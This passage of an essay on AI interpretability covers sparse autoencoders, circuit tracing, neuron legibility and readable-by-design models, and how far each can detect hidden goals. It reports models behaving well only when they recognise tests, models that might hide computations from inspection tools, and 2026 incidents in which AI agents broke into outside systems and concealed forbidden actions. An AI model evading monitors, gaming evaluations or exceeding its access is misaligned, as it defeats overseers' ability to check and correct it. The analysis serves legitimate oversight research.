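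| Users won't get true explanations from AI systems | 61% of those who answered Grace and colleagues | They were asked about 2028, and gave even odds for some systems in 2043 |
| Models' reasoning will become harder to monitor | Pachocki | He expects a gradual loss |

It is fair to say that leading practitioners expect opacity if that means lacking a full account of how a model works. On detecting deception, the evidence collected here comes mostly from one well-placed person with stated doubts. On written reasoning, it comes from an executive who has good access to the evidence but made only a brief remark. None of these people predicts that models will be unreadable at every level. Bryon Aragam, quoted by Chicago Booth, disagrees even about the full account, saying that developers could build "the biggest, deepest neural network" and still design it to be interpretable from the start. He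 is talking about a different way of building models, so he could be right even if the pessimists are right about the models companies build now.

### Minds may have no short description

Pessimists can draw on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Sutton wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had tried to build human knowledge into their programs, but general methods that used more computation eventually worked better. He concluded, among other things, that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He advised researchers to build systems that can discover this complexity instead of trying to write it down themselves.

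The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, fill about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A book of 100,000 words fills about 0.6 megabytes, so the weights take up as much space as 1.35 million books. Engineers can often round weights to 4 bits without much harm to a model, but these weights would still take up as much space as more than 300,000 books.

A book that let a reader predict all of Llama's answers would have to include the model's French vocabulary, its chemistry and everything it has learned about the plots of thousands of films, because all of these affect what it says. No single book could hold that much. If understanding a model means having a short description that can replace it, the pessimists are right that the most capable models will stay opaque, even with better tools.

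An overseer needs much less than a full account of what a model represents. Nobody can summarise the contents of a large library, but a visitor can learn how the catalogue works in ten minutes and find out whether the library has anything on poisons. Similarly, the question of whether a model represents a particular statement as false may have a short, correct answer, even if there is no short account of everything else it represents. Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for large-scale patterns depends on such answers existing.

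Sutton's lesson is about how to build capable systems, and it doesn't quite imply that they must be opaque. One of his examples, Deep Blue, relied on massive search and used far more computation than its predecessors without becoming a black box. Opacity comes from learning, which produces parameters with no labels to explain them, so Sutton's essay supports the case for opacity only to the extent that the best systems have to learn most of what they know.

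### Training does not reward clarity

Nanda compares training to evolution, arguing that neither process favors results that people can understand. This is clearly true of the loss function used to train language models.

But a process that doesn't reward clarity can still produce some useful mechanisms that people can understand. Evolution didn't shape the heart to be easy to study, yet William Harvey worked out in the seventeenth century that it pumps blood around the body. Claude's "spider" pattern, which formed without anyone asking for it, is a small example in a language model. Nanda uses the comparison with evolution to encourage interpretability researchers, since biologists have learned a great deal about organisms that nobody designed.

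Nanda thinks models contain some clean structure and a huge "long tail" of special cases, rough rules and half-learned habits. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, are in the clean part, but says he can't be sure. The argument from training is strongest on this point, because nothing in the penalty favours putting deception where researchers can find it. They need some other reason to think it is there, and at present they are only guessing that it is.

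In The Standard's *Inner workings of AI an enigma*, Nanda calls understanding a whole language model "somewhat analogous" to fully understanding the human brain. The comparison suggests a discouragingly large task, but it slightly understates the advantages researchers have. They can rerun a model as often as they like under exactly the same conditions with one small change, which, as he told Wiblin, neuroscientists can't do with a person's brain.

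### Companies may not wait

Even if people could eventually understand frontier models, companies might not wait until they do. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), a study of how people should work with autonomous systems, argues that the pressure to create more advanced AI is likely to make AI more opaque. Nanda is also pessimistic, partly because he doubts that researchers can overcome the obstacles before competition leads companies to deploy AI at or above human level.

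One reply is that opacity costs AI companies money. Amodei points out that businesses keep AI out of some financial and safety-critical work because they can't set limits on its errors. The law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions, so using a model whose decisions can't be explained may be illegal. An AI company that understood how its model worked would have more customers.

This incentive is real, but offering explanations does not ensure that people understand the software. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* notes that a so-called explainable model can be as opaque in practice as one without explanations. When lenders must give reasons, any reasons that satisfy the regulator are enough. A bank could also comply by using a small scorecard for mortgages, which would not help anyone understand frontier models.

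Another reply is that companies do sometimes slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on a test. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI then slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security. This counts against the crudest version of the argument, that no company can ever risk pausing. But OpenAI was responding to a break-in, and a lack of understanding of how models work seldom causes such an obvious emergency by itself.

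Competition is therefore a good reason to expect companies to deploy models before anyone understands them, but it does little to explain why models are opaque. Llama 3.1 405B is no longer near the frontier, and researchers have been free to study its weights at their own pace since 2024. They still don't understand it, which suggests that haste is not the main obstacle.

### Models may think in concepts that people lack

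A model that surpasses people at some task may do so by using ideas that no person has had. An interpretability tool that labels activations with human words would have no good label for such an idea. It might omit the idea or, worse, label it as the nearest familiar one.

Four grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's concepts, which suggests that people can learn at least some such ideas. But they were four of the best players in the world, and chess is a small subject. An idea that depends on many other new ideas would be harder to learn. A doctor from 1800 who found the word "antibody" in a modern colleague's notes could come to understand it, but she would need to learn about cells and proteins first. If a model produced ideas like this faster than people could learn them, its overseers would fall further behind, even though they could learn any one of the ideas.

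Horvitz and West also warn, TechRadar reports, that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems. Human engineers currently choose a model's architecture and training data, so they at least understand those choices. They may understand less if AI makes them. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* goes further and calls systems opaque in principle if they rewrite their own programs while running, since people can't be certain which code was running at a given moment. That seems too strong, because a developer could save a copy of every version, though this would be expensive. It would be harder to understand all of the copies.

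AI systems might also do the work of interpreting models. Nanda has said that he can't reason well about what would happen if vast numbers of them worked on interpretability, and he considers this the biggest gap in his forecast. An overseer who relied on these systems would need some way to check their work. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident have already faced this problem. They had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", as quoted by VandeHei and Allen.

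The overseer can partly check the translation, though, without trusting the AI that produced it. Suppose the AI translates a pattern of activity as some unfamiliar idea, and predicts that removing the pattern will make the model fail at one kind of problem but not at another. She can remove the pattern and test the prediction. Successful predictions would give her some reason to believe the translation before she fully understood it.

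### It is hard to show that nothing is hidden

Ruling out a hidden goal is harder than finding one, because an investigator has to be confident about every place the goal could be, rather than look in one right place. Nanda considers this one of the main reasons interpretability won't be highly reliable. He asks how much of a model researchers would need to understand before they could declare it free of deception, and whether 90%, 99% or 99.99% would be enough.

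A small calculation shows why the answer matters. Let h be the probability, before any inspection, that a model has a hidden goal, and let m be the probability that the inspection misses a goal that is there. Assume that the inspection never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal is

hm / (hm + 1 − h)

Suppose h is 10% and the inspection misses one hidden goal in ten. A clean result then lowers the probability of a hidden goal to about 1.1%. That is a big improvement, but it may not be enough for a model that will run a power grid. To lower the probability to 0.1%, the inspection would have to miss fewer than one hidden goal in a hundred.

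The investigator would also need to know that her method was this good. She could test it on models in which colleagues had planted goals. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.9% of them, she would have to catch the planted goal in about 330 models in a row. This assumes that planted goals resemble the ones that arise by accident, and that the next model will hide things in the same way as the last. Wiblin pointed out in his interview with Nanda that researchers may learn to recognise the signs of deception in older models, only for a new model to show different signs. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that a particular tool can't read them, although Nanda thinks this may be harder than faking an answer.

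One suggested way around the problem is to discard the part of the model that nobody understands. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a new one from the understood parts alone, which would remove anything hidden in the rest. But this works only if "understood" is defined very strictly. If a researcher labels a pattern "politeness" and copies its exact values into the new model, she also copies any other information those values carry.

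Behavioural tests have the same difficulty, because they can't prove that a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tried. Inspection is still useful. If two methods each miss one hidden goal in ten, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only one in a hundred. In the example above, two clean results would lower the probability of a hidden goal to about 0.1%. This is why Nanda recommends layers of imperfect safeguards. However, the mistakes may not be independent, since a goal that is unusually well hidden from one method may also be well hidden from the other.

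An investigator also doesn't need to understand most of a model to show that something is wrong with it. Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than about using it to certify that one is safe.

### What the theorems prove

The arguments so far concern what researchers are likely to manage. Some theoretical work asks whether the task has limits that effort can't overcome.

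Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham (2025) studied the search for circuits, parts of a network that account for one of its behaviours. Let M be the network, and let M_S be what remains of it when only the units in a set S stay active. S is a sufficient circuit for an input x if

M_S(x) = M(x)

A researcher would like to find the smallest set that works, because it should be the easiest to understand. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to try one by one. A clever method might avoid trying most of them, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem, and many others like it, are NP-hard even for simple networks without attention. So no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe. For many of these problems, even approximating the answer is just as hard. They also found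 that some related problems are easier. For example, there is a fast way to find a circuit that works and contains at least one unit it can't do without, if the circuit doesn't have to be the smallest.

These theorems are about the worst case. They show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but not that the networks companies train are among them. The history of training is a good reason not to assume that they are. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a network with only three nodes is NP-complete, yet companies now train networks with hundreds of billions of weights. Gradient descent doesn't find the best weights for every possible dataset, but it finds good enough weights for the data people actually have.

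Methods for finding circuits could succeed in the same way, but their failures are harder to notice. Engineers can tell when training goes badly because they can measure the penalty at every step. Nobody can directly measure whether a circuit matches the full model on every possible input, because there are too many inputs to try. A method that worked on most networks could therefore fail on an important one without anyone noticing.

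Another problem is that a network may have more than one explanation. Consider a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it might check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either. Both procedures give the same answer in all four cases, so looking inside the network seems the obvious way to tell which one it uses.

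Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, more than one passed the causal tests researchers use to show that a network implements an algorithm. Even with all of the weights and the ability to try every input, they could not narrow the candidates to one explanation using the usual standards.

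This is more troubling than the hardness results, because a faster computer wouldn't help. But it shows only that those standards are too weak to settle the matter, and researchers can add further tests. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of a real language model that researchers had edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the model gave directions to Rome. The edit might have replaced the old fact, or it might have added a new record so "loud" that it drowned out the old one. Either would produce the same directions. Later work separated the two explanations with a prompt that mentioned a love of the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born. An edited model could answer "Rome". That answer is hard to explain if the edit only replaced one fact, but a record loud enough to interfere with other questions could easily produce it.

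Méloux and colleagues also suggest that people may not need a unique explanation, as long as theirs lets them predict and control what the network does. This seems right for many purposes. For example, it doesn't matter which procedure the two-input network follows, because both always give the same answer. But the difference would matter a great deal if one explanation of a model's truthfulness was that it aims to be honest, and another was that it expects someone to check. Both would fit every answer anyone had checked, but they would lead to different predictions about the unchecked answers.

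## The case that models can be read, and how far reading has got

Optimists about interpretability claim that people will learn to find a model's serious problems by looking inside it, and will learn soon enough for it to matter. This doesn't require every network to have a single correct explanation. Dario Amodei made the best-known version of the case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He also said he would bet strongly on a fuller "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, a check-up that would look for a tendency to lie or seek power, weak spots in the model's safeguards and much else.

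Neither target requires a full account of how a model works, so Amodei could accept most of what the pessimists say about weights having no short description. He only needs the scan to reveal what is dangerous. But he worried about the timing, because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, well before his scanner would be ready.

### Reasons for optimism

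The first reason is the experimental access that Nanda contrasted with neuroscience. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) points out that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once and silence or stimulate any of them. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho argues that models should therefore be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have understood rather well with much worse data. This access makes experiments easier to run, but researchers have had it since the first neural networks, so it doesn't by itself explain why they should start to succeed now.

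Ho's better evidence is that researchers who look inside models keep finding orderly structures that nobody designed. His company, Goodfire, studied Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the model's activations. Other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation.

Optimists also expect AI to do much of the reading. Ho guessed in 2025 that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. Suppose each of them could identify and label one of a model's concepts in ten minutes. Working 2,000 hours a year, 150 people would label 1.8 million concepts annually. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion, which would keep them busy for about 550 years. Anthropic already has AI systems label what its tools find, and Goodfire uses AI agents to run experiments.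 Ho concedes that success isn't guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will eventually be able to explain. (Goodfire sells interpretability, so it also has a commercial reason to be hopeful.)

### More concepts than neurons

Early interpretability researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the middle of a feed-forward network, and each layer of Llama has 53,248 of them. Researchers found some neurons like this in image models, including one that detected cars, partly from the wheels underneath. But when Amodei, Olah and their colleagues turned to language models in 2021, they found that most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

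Anthropic's explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern spread over many neurons, and letting the directions overlap. Some writers, such as nuppal (2026) in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, use "superposition" for the mixed-up neurons themselves. The distinction matters because someone can accept that neurons look mixed up and still doubt the explanation.

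A network with only two neurons can show how the packing works. Suppose it has to store three concepts, "cat", "contract" and "Paris", and gives them these directions:

cat = (1, 0), contract = (−0.5, 0.87), Paris = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a text is about cats, the network sets its neurons to (1, 0). To read a concept back, it multiplies the activations by that concept's direction, entry by entry, adds the products and replaces any negative total with zero. "Cat" comes out as 1. The other two concepts come out as −0.5, which becomes zero, so the network has stored three concepts in two neurons without any error. If the text mentions cats and contracts, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts are read correctly but at about 0.5 instead of 1. If all three concepts are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0) and the network cannot recover any of them.

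Superposition therefore works only if few concepts occur together, which is usually true of language. Very little text is about cats, contracts and Paris at once. Large models also have much more room than the example, where any two directions overlap by one half. In Llama's working memory, which holds 16,384 numbers per token, two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 1/128. A model of that size could hold millions of directions that hardly interfere with one another. Gradient descent can produce superposition because storing more concepts improves the model's predictions.

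### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher who sees a pair of neurons with the values (0.5, 0.87) doesn't know which directions the network uses. Researchers try to recover them by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder.

The researcher first runs the model on a large amount of text and saves its activations at one layer. Each saved list of activations, x, goes into the autoencoder, which has a long list of candidate directions d₁, d₂, …, dₘ. Researchers call these features, and they usually choose many more of them than the layer has neurons. For each feature, the autoencoder computes a strength

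fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

where eᵢ is the pattern that it looks for in x and cᵢ shifts the threshold at which the feature becomes active. It then tries to rebuild x from the active features:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + ε

Here b is a constant and ε is whatever the features fail to capture. Training adjusts e, c, d and b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the saved activations:

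loss = ‖ε‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared size of the error. The second grows with the total strength of the active features, so it favours descriptions that use only a few. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between the two terms, and keeps every direction d at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the second term without using fewer features, by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

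Suppose the autoencoder has found the three directions above, uses the same directions for reading, and sets b and c to zero. Given x = (0.9, 0.1), it computes strengths of 0.9 for "cat" and zero for the other two. It therefore rebuilds x as (0.9, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0.1). With λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.19. A perfect reconstruction, using 0.96 of "cat" and 0.12 of "contract", would have a higher loss of about 0.215.

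That is deliberate, because a short description is easier to read and small leftovers are often noise. But the loss doesn't distinguish noise from a faint trace of something important. If the 0.1 came from a fourth concept the autoencoder had never found, the researcher would see only "cat".

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They extracted more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. To interpret a feature, a researcher or an AI reads the passages in which it is most active and proposes a label. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from 2024, Anthropic found features as subtle as "genres of music that express discontent". When its researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

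As in the "spider" experiment, researchers can test a feature's label by changing the feature. In preliminary work published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Purvi Goel and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions that it answered with 100% accuracy. When they added wording that suggested harmful intent, accuracy fell to 48.1%. When they then suppressed one feature associated with refusal, accuracy rose to 93%, so the model still knew most of the material. Someone who saw only its earlier answers might have concluded that it didn't.

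### Tracing one answer

Features show what a model represents at one point in its processing, while circuit tracing aims to show how the model gets from one feature to the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital, or it could have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly.

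The researchers began by training a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations at one point, whereas a transcoder predicts a feed-forward network's output from its input, using features that are easier to interpret. They could therefore replace the feed-forward network with the transcoder. Its predictions are imperfect, so for each prompt they added the difference back in as a separate "error" term. They also fixed the attention pattern (which tokens draw on which) at its values in the real model.

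After these changes, the effect of one feature on a later one is its strength multiplied by the weight of their connection. If "Texas" has strength 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has weight 0.6, "Texas" contributes 1.2. The researchers calculated these contributions for the whole prompt, discarded the weak ones and grouped similar features. The resulting diagram led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". It also contained a weaker direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so both guesses about the model were partly right.

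A diagram like this describes the substitute model, which might reach the same answer in a different way from Claude. The researchers therefore replaced the "Texas" features in Claude itself with those for California. It then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that Claude does use the step through Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published only successful cases. Even a successful diagram leaves out much of what the model does, and working one out took a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words. An AI agent today may produce thousands of words before it finishes a task. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, but when he wrote, researchers had found only a small number by hand.

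Fixing the attention pattern also leaves a gap, because the diagram can't show why the model drew on one word rather than another. nuppal has tried to fill that gap for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by building separate transcoders for attention and the feed-forward networks. The attention transcoders use about 10 to 20 active features per token. This is a sensible next step, but GPT-2 is tiny compared with a frontier model.

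### What the features leave out

Amodei says researchers have found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, out of perhaps a billion concepts, or about 3%. Even that is an overestimate, because around two thirds of the features in Anthropic's largest autoencoder never became active on the text its researchers used to check them. The features also accounted for only about 65% of the variation in the activations they were supposed to describe, leaving up to 35% in the error term, ε.

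A large reconstruction error ε might be harmless if it consisted of noise. Researchers can test this by letting a model continue from the rebuilt activations instead of the real ones. When OpenAI's researchers did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. So the error contained a lot that GPT-4 was using, and anyone who understood every feature would have understood a considerably weaker model. The missing abilities could easily be the ones that made GPT-4 worth worrying about. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists these errors among the field's unsolved problems.

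Readable features don't by themselves show that a researcher has found something the model learned to do. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and an automated grader rated many of the features about as easy to interpret as those from trained models.

The most damaging result came from Google DeepMind in March 2025. Its interpretability team wanted to detect requests with harmful intent, including ones disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The team compared a baseline probe, a small classifier trained directly on the model's activations, with classifiers that could use only a few sparse autoencoder features. A single feature wasn't enough to fit even the training examples. With about twenty features, the classifier did well on requests similar to its training examples but distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds.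 The probe was nearly perfect on both.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that the team had expected the opposite. They thought a classifier built from meaningful features would cope better with unfamiliar requests because it would be less likely to rely on chance patterns in the training data. But a probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. Sparse autoencoders have also done badly on other tests, including AxBench, which measures how well methods can detect and control concepts.

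This comparison is a little unfair as a verdict on reading in general. A probe needs labelled examples, so the researcher has to know what she is looking for. If a model has a hidden goal that nobody has thought of, she has no examples to train on, but she might still notice an odd feature. DeepMind's team reached much the same view. They found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things they hadn't expected, such as representations of whether a model knows facts about a person or place, but a purpose-built dataset worked better when they already had a clear question.

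### Were the neurons readable all along?

Sparse autoencoders are necessary only if a network's own neurons are too mixed up to read directly. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped introduce the original evidence that they are, now thinks he and the rest of the field misread it. In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that neural networks are mostly legible as they are.

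Cammarata's strongest evidence is about InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer contained almost no neurons that researchers could interpret. He retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary improvements that engineers had since devised to help deep networks learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, so that one neuron handled many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. If superposition were the explanation for uninterpretable neurons, the smallest versions should have packed unrelated things together instead.

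Cammarata also returned to a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to spread its output over neurons for dogs. They thought then that the network was storing "car" there so that later neurons could read it back. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example.

Estimates of how many neurons in language models can be interpreted have risen a lot. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year could interpret about 1.7% of neurons. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata now counts these "poles" separately. In Qwen3-32B, a more recent Chinese model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones, leaving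 only 2–4% unexplained. Many of the apparent mixtures could be explained by how the neuron developed. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think its triggers were arbitrary.

Cammarata calls his audits preliminary and admits that the percentages depend on how strictly one defines a single job. A Titanic neuron that also responds weakly to steam engines could count as having one job or two. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports stricter tests on another Qwen model with 35 billion weights. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the feed-forward layers for each input raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2.0, the probability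 of the right token would fall by about 6% on average. Researchers can therefore concentrate on the few strongly active neurons. AI agents wrote short descriptions of individual neurons, and a second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.

Random text makes this test fairly easy. It is easy to tell that a neuron for Colorado won't fire on a recipe or a football report, but harder to tell it apart from a neuron for the Rocky Mountains. High accuracy can also mislead when a neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage in a hundred, and the predictions are 95% accurate both when it fires and when it doesn't, the model will pick about six passages out of a hundred, and only about one of them will be right. Tigges and colleagues also ran more demanding tests. Working only from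 a description, agents could write text that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens, which would be hard to do if the description were badly wrong.

If these results hold up, they remove one of the main obstacles. A researcher who works with a model's own neurons doesn't need to rebuild anything, so she has no ε unless she chooses to ignore the weak activations, and then she can measure the effect of ignoring them. But a list of neurons doesn't explain the model. Llama 3.1 405B has 6.7 million neurons, or 13.4 million poles. If researchers couldn't explain 2–4% of these poles, as in Qwen, about 270,000 to 540,000 would remain unexplained. They would also need to work out how the readable ones combine.

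The work has attracted both interest and doubt. OpenAI has discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it, and Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026). Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. He has a good case that people gave up on neurons too early, and the InceptionV1 experiment is hard to explain away. For frontier language models, the case is newer and comes mainly from one company.

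### Settling for partial reading

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering", which aims for a complete account of how a model works, to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Its members now choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on today's models that they can use to measure progress, and start with the simplest method that might work.

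Their favourite example comes from Anthropic. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, Anthropic's usual tests for misaligned behaviour found a rate of 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it did. Lindsey's team took a pair of prompts that differed in whether they suggested a test, and used the difference between the resulting activations as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted this direction while the model was running, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had corrected the measurement with only a rough idea of what was happening inside Claude. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, emphasises how simple the method was. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of research.

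The 8% is uncertain because subtracting a direction can change more than the researcher intends. It might, for example, make the model less careful in general, which could also make it misbehave more often. DeepMind's team calls this a core difficulty of such experiments. But a corrected figure with some error is clearly better than a 0% that depends on the model knowing it is being tested.

The team gave up near-complete reverse-engineering as its own goal, along with most of its research on sparse autoencoders. It reports that the autoencoders' errors show "no signs of going away". It also points to self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher removes one part, so an important component can look useless. The team still works with activations, tests rival explanations, and uses sparse autoencoders for exploration. Its members may still follow their curiosity,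 but they aim to stop after two weeks and find a task that would validate what they learned. They don't want everyone else to abandon the ambitious work, which they describe as one bet among several.

Some readers thought this conceded too much. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asked how Newton or Darwin would have fared if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, since "most people pivot quietly".

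Cammarata's essay gives the first commenter some support. He spent many months looking at neurons that most of the field had dismissed, and a two-week limit might have stopped him. But his colleagues made the finding much more convincing by using it to make predictions that could fail, which is what DeepMind asks for. The test that would matter most to an overseer is whether the readable parts can catch something that a simple probe misses, and sparse autoencoders failed that test.

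Anthropic's team has now made a similar move. For years its main aim was to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how those parts interact. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. It now favours research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. Lindsey attributes the change more to demand than to failure. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking". Newer models also reason more without writing it down, so the company expects to depend more on their activations.

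The team still does basic science on how models think and how training shapes them, but it no longer treats complete decomposition into parts as its main task. It has kept many of the tools. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool". In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described a more reliable version of the lens that revealed "spider" in the experiment with the web-spinning animal. Anthropic also has a decoder that turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used it in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

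Both teams therefore treat a partial reading as one source of evidence among several, in line with Nanda's advice to layer imperfect safeguards. This seems right given the Sonnet 4.5 case, where the behavioural tests failed because the model recognised them as tests, and a crude reading of its activations revealed the failure.

### Where Amodei's goal stands

Anthropic's change of direction is consistent with its goal for 2027, which was always about detecting problems. Research on catching misbehaviour is arguably a more direct way to reach that goal than cataloguing every feature. But "reliably" detecting "most" problems is a demanding standard. Knowing whether interpretability detects most problems requires knowing how many a model has, which nobody does outside experiments where the problems were planted deliberately. Reliable detection also requires a low rate of misses across new models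 and new kinds of problem.

The successes so far are impressive but narrow, such as detecting signs inside a model that it was treating a situation as a possible test without saying so. In the security incidents of 2026, Lindsey's team helped explain what had gone wrong after the models had misbehaved. A tool that reliably detected most problems should have flagged the misbehavior earlier. Anthropic has between four weeks and thirteen months left to meet its goal of having such a tool, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year, and it looks more likely to miss the goal than to meet it. Amodei's bet on an MRI for AI runs until between 2030 and 2035, and if Cammarata is right about neurons, it looks more likely to succeed now than when Amodei made it.

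## The case for building readable models, and what it costs

Interpretability researchers usually start with a finished model and try to work out what it learned in training. A smaller group would rather change the training so that it produces a model people can read. They see opacity as a design choice, because developers choose the penalty that training minimises and could add a term for clarity. The usual objection is that a readable model would perform worse.

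### Where readability costs nothing

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether the police will arrest someone again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and its formula is secret. An algorithm called CORELS used data from Broward County, Florida, to produce three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

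CORELS keeps its lists short by charging for length. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule, adding a fourth rule is worthwhile only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. The loss function used to train a language model normally has no such penalty.

COMPAS is weak evidence about neural networks, though. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that 130 inputs and a secret formula gave the courts no extra accuracy. Her work on New York City's electricity grid is more relevant. The learning algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% in performance on the same data, so a readable one performed almost as well as the best.

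Rudin explains such results with the "Rashomon set", the set of all models that fit a dataset about equally well. When data is limited, this set is large, and a large set probably contains a simple model.

Rudin's evidence mostly concerns tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, debt or number of arrests. A language model receives tokens and has to learn useful features. She accepts that deep learning has a major advantage with images, which raise the same difficulty. Her collaborators built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with stored examples, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they started from, but their measure of similarity still comes from a trained network.

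Many different language models may also predict equally well, but all of them have to store too much to be described briefly. A readable language model would have to be huge and have an orderly structure, and Rudin's examples don't show what it would take to build one.

### Setting most weights to zero

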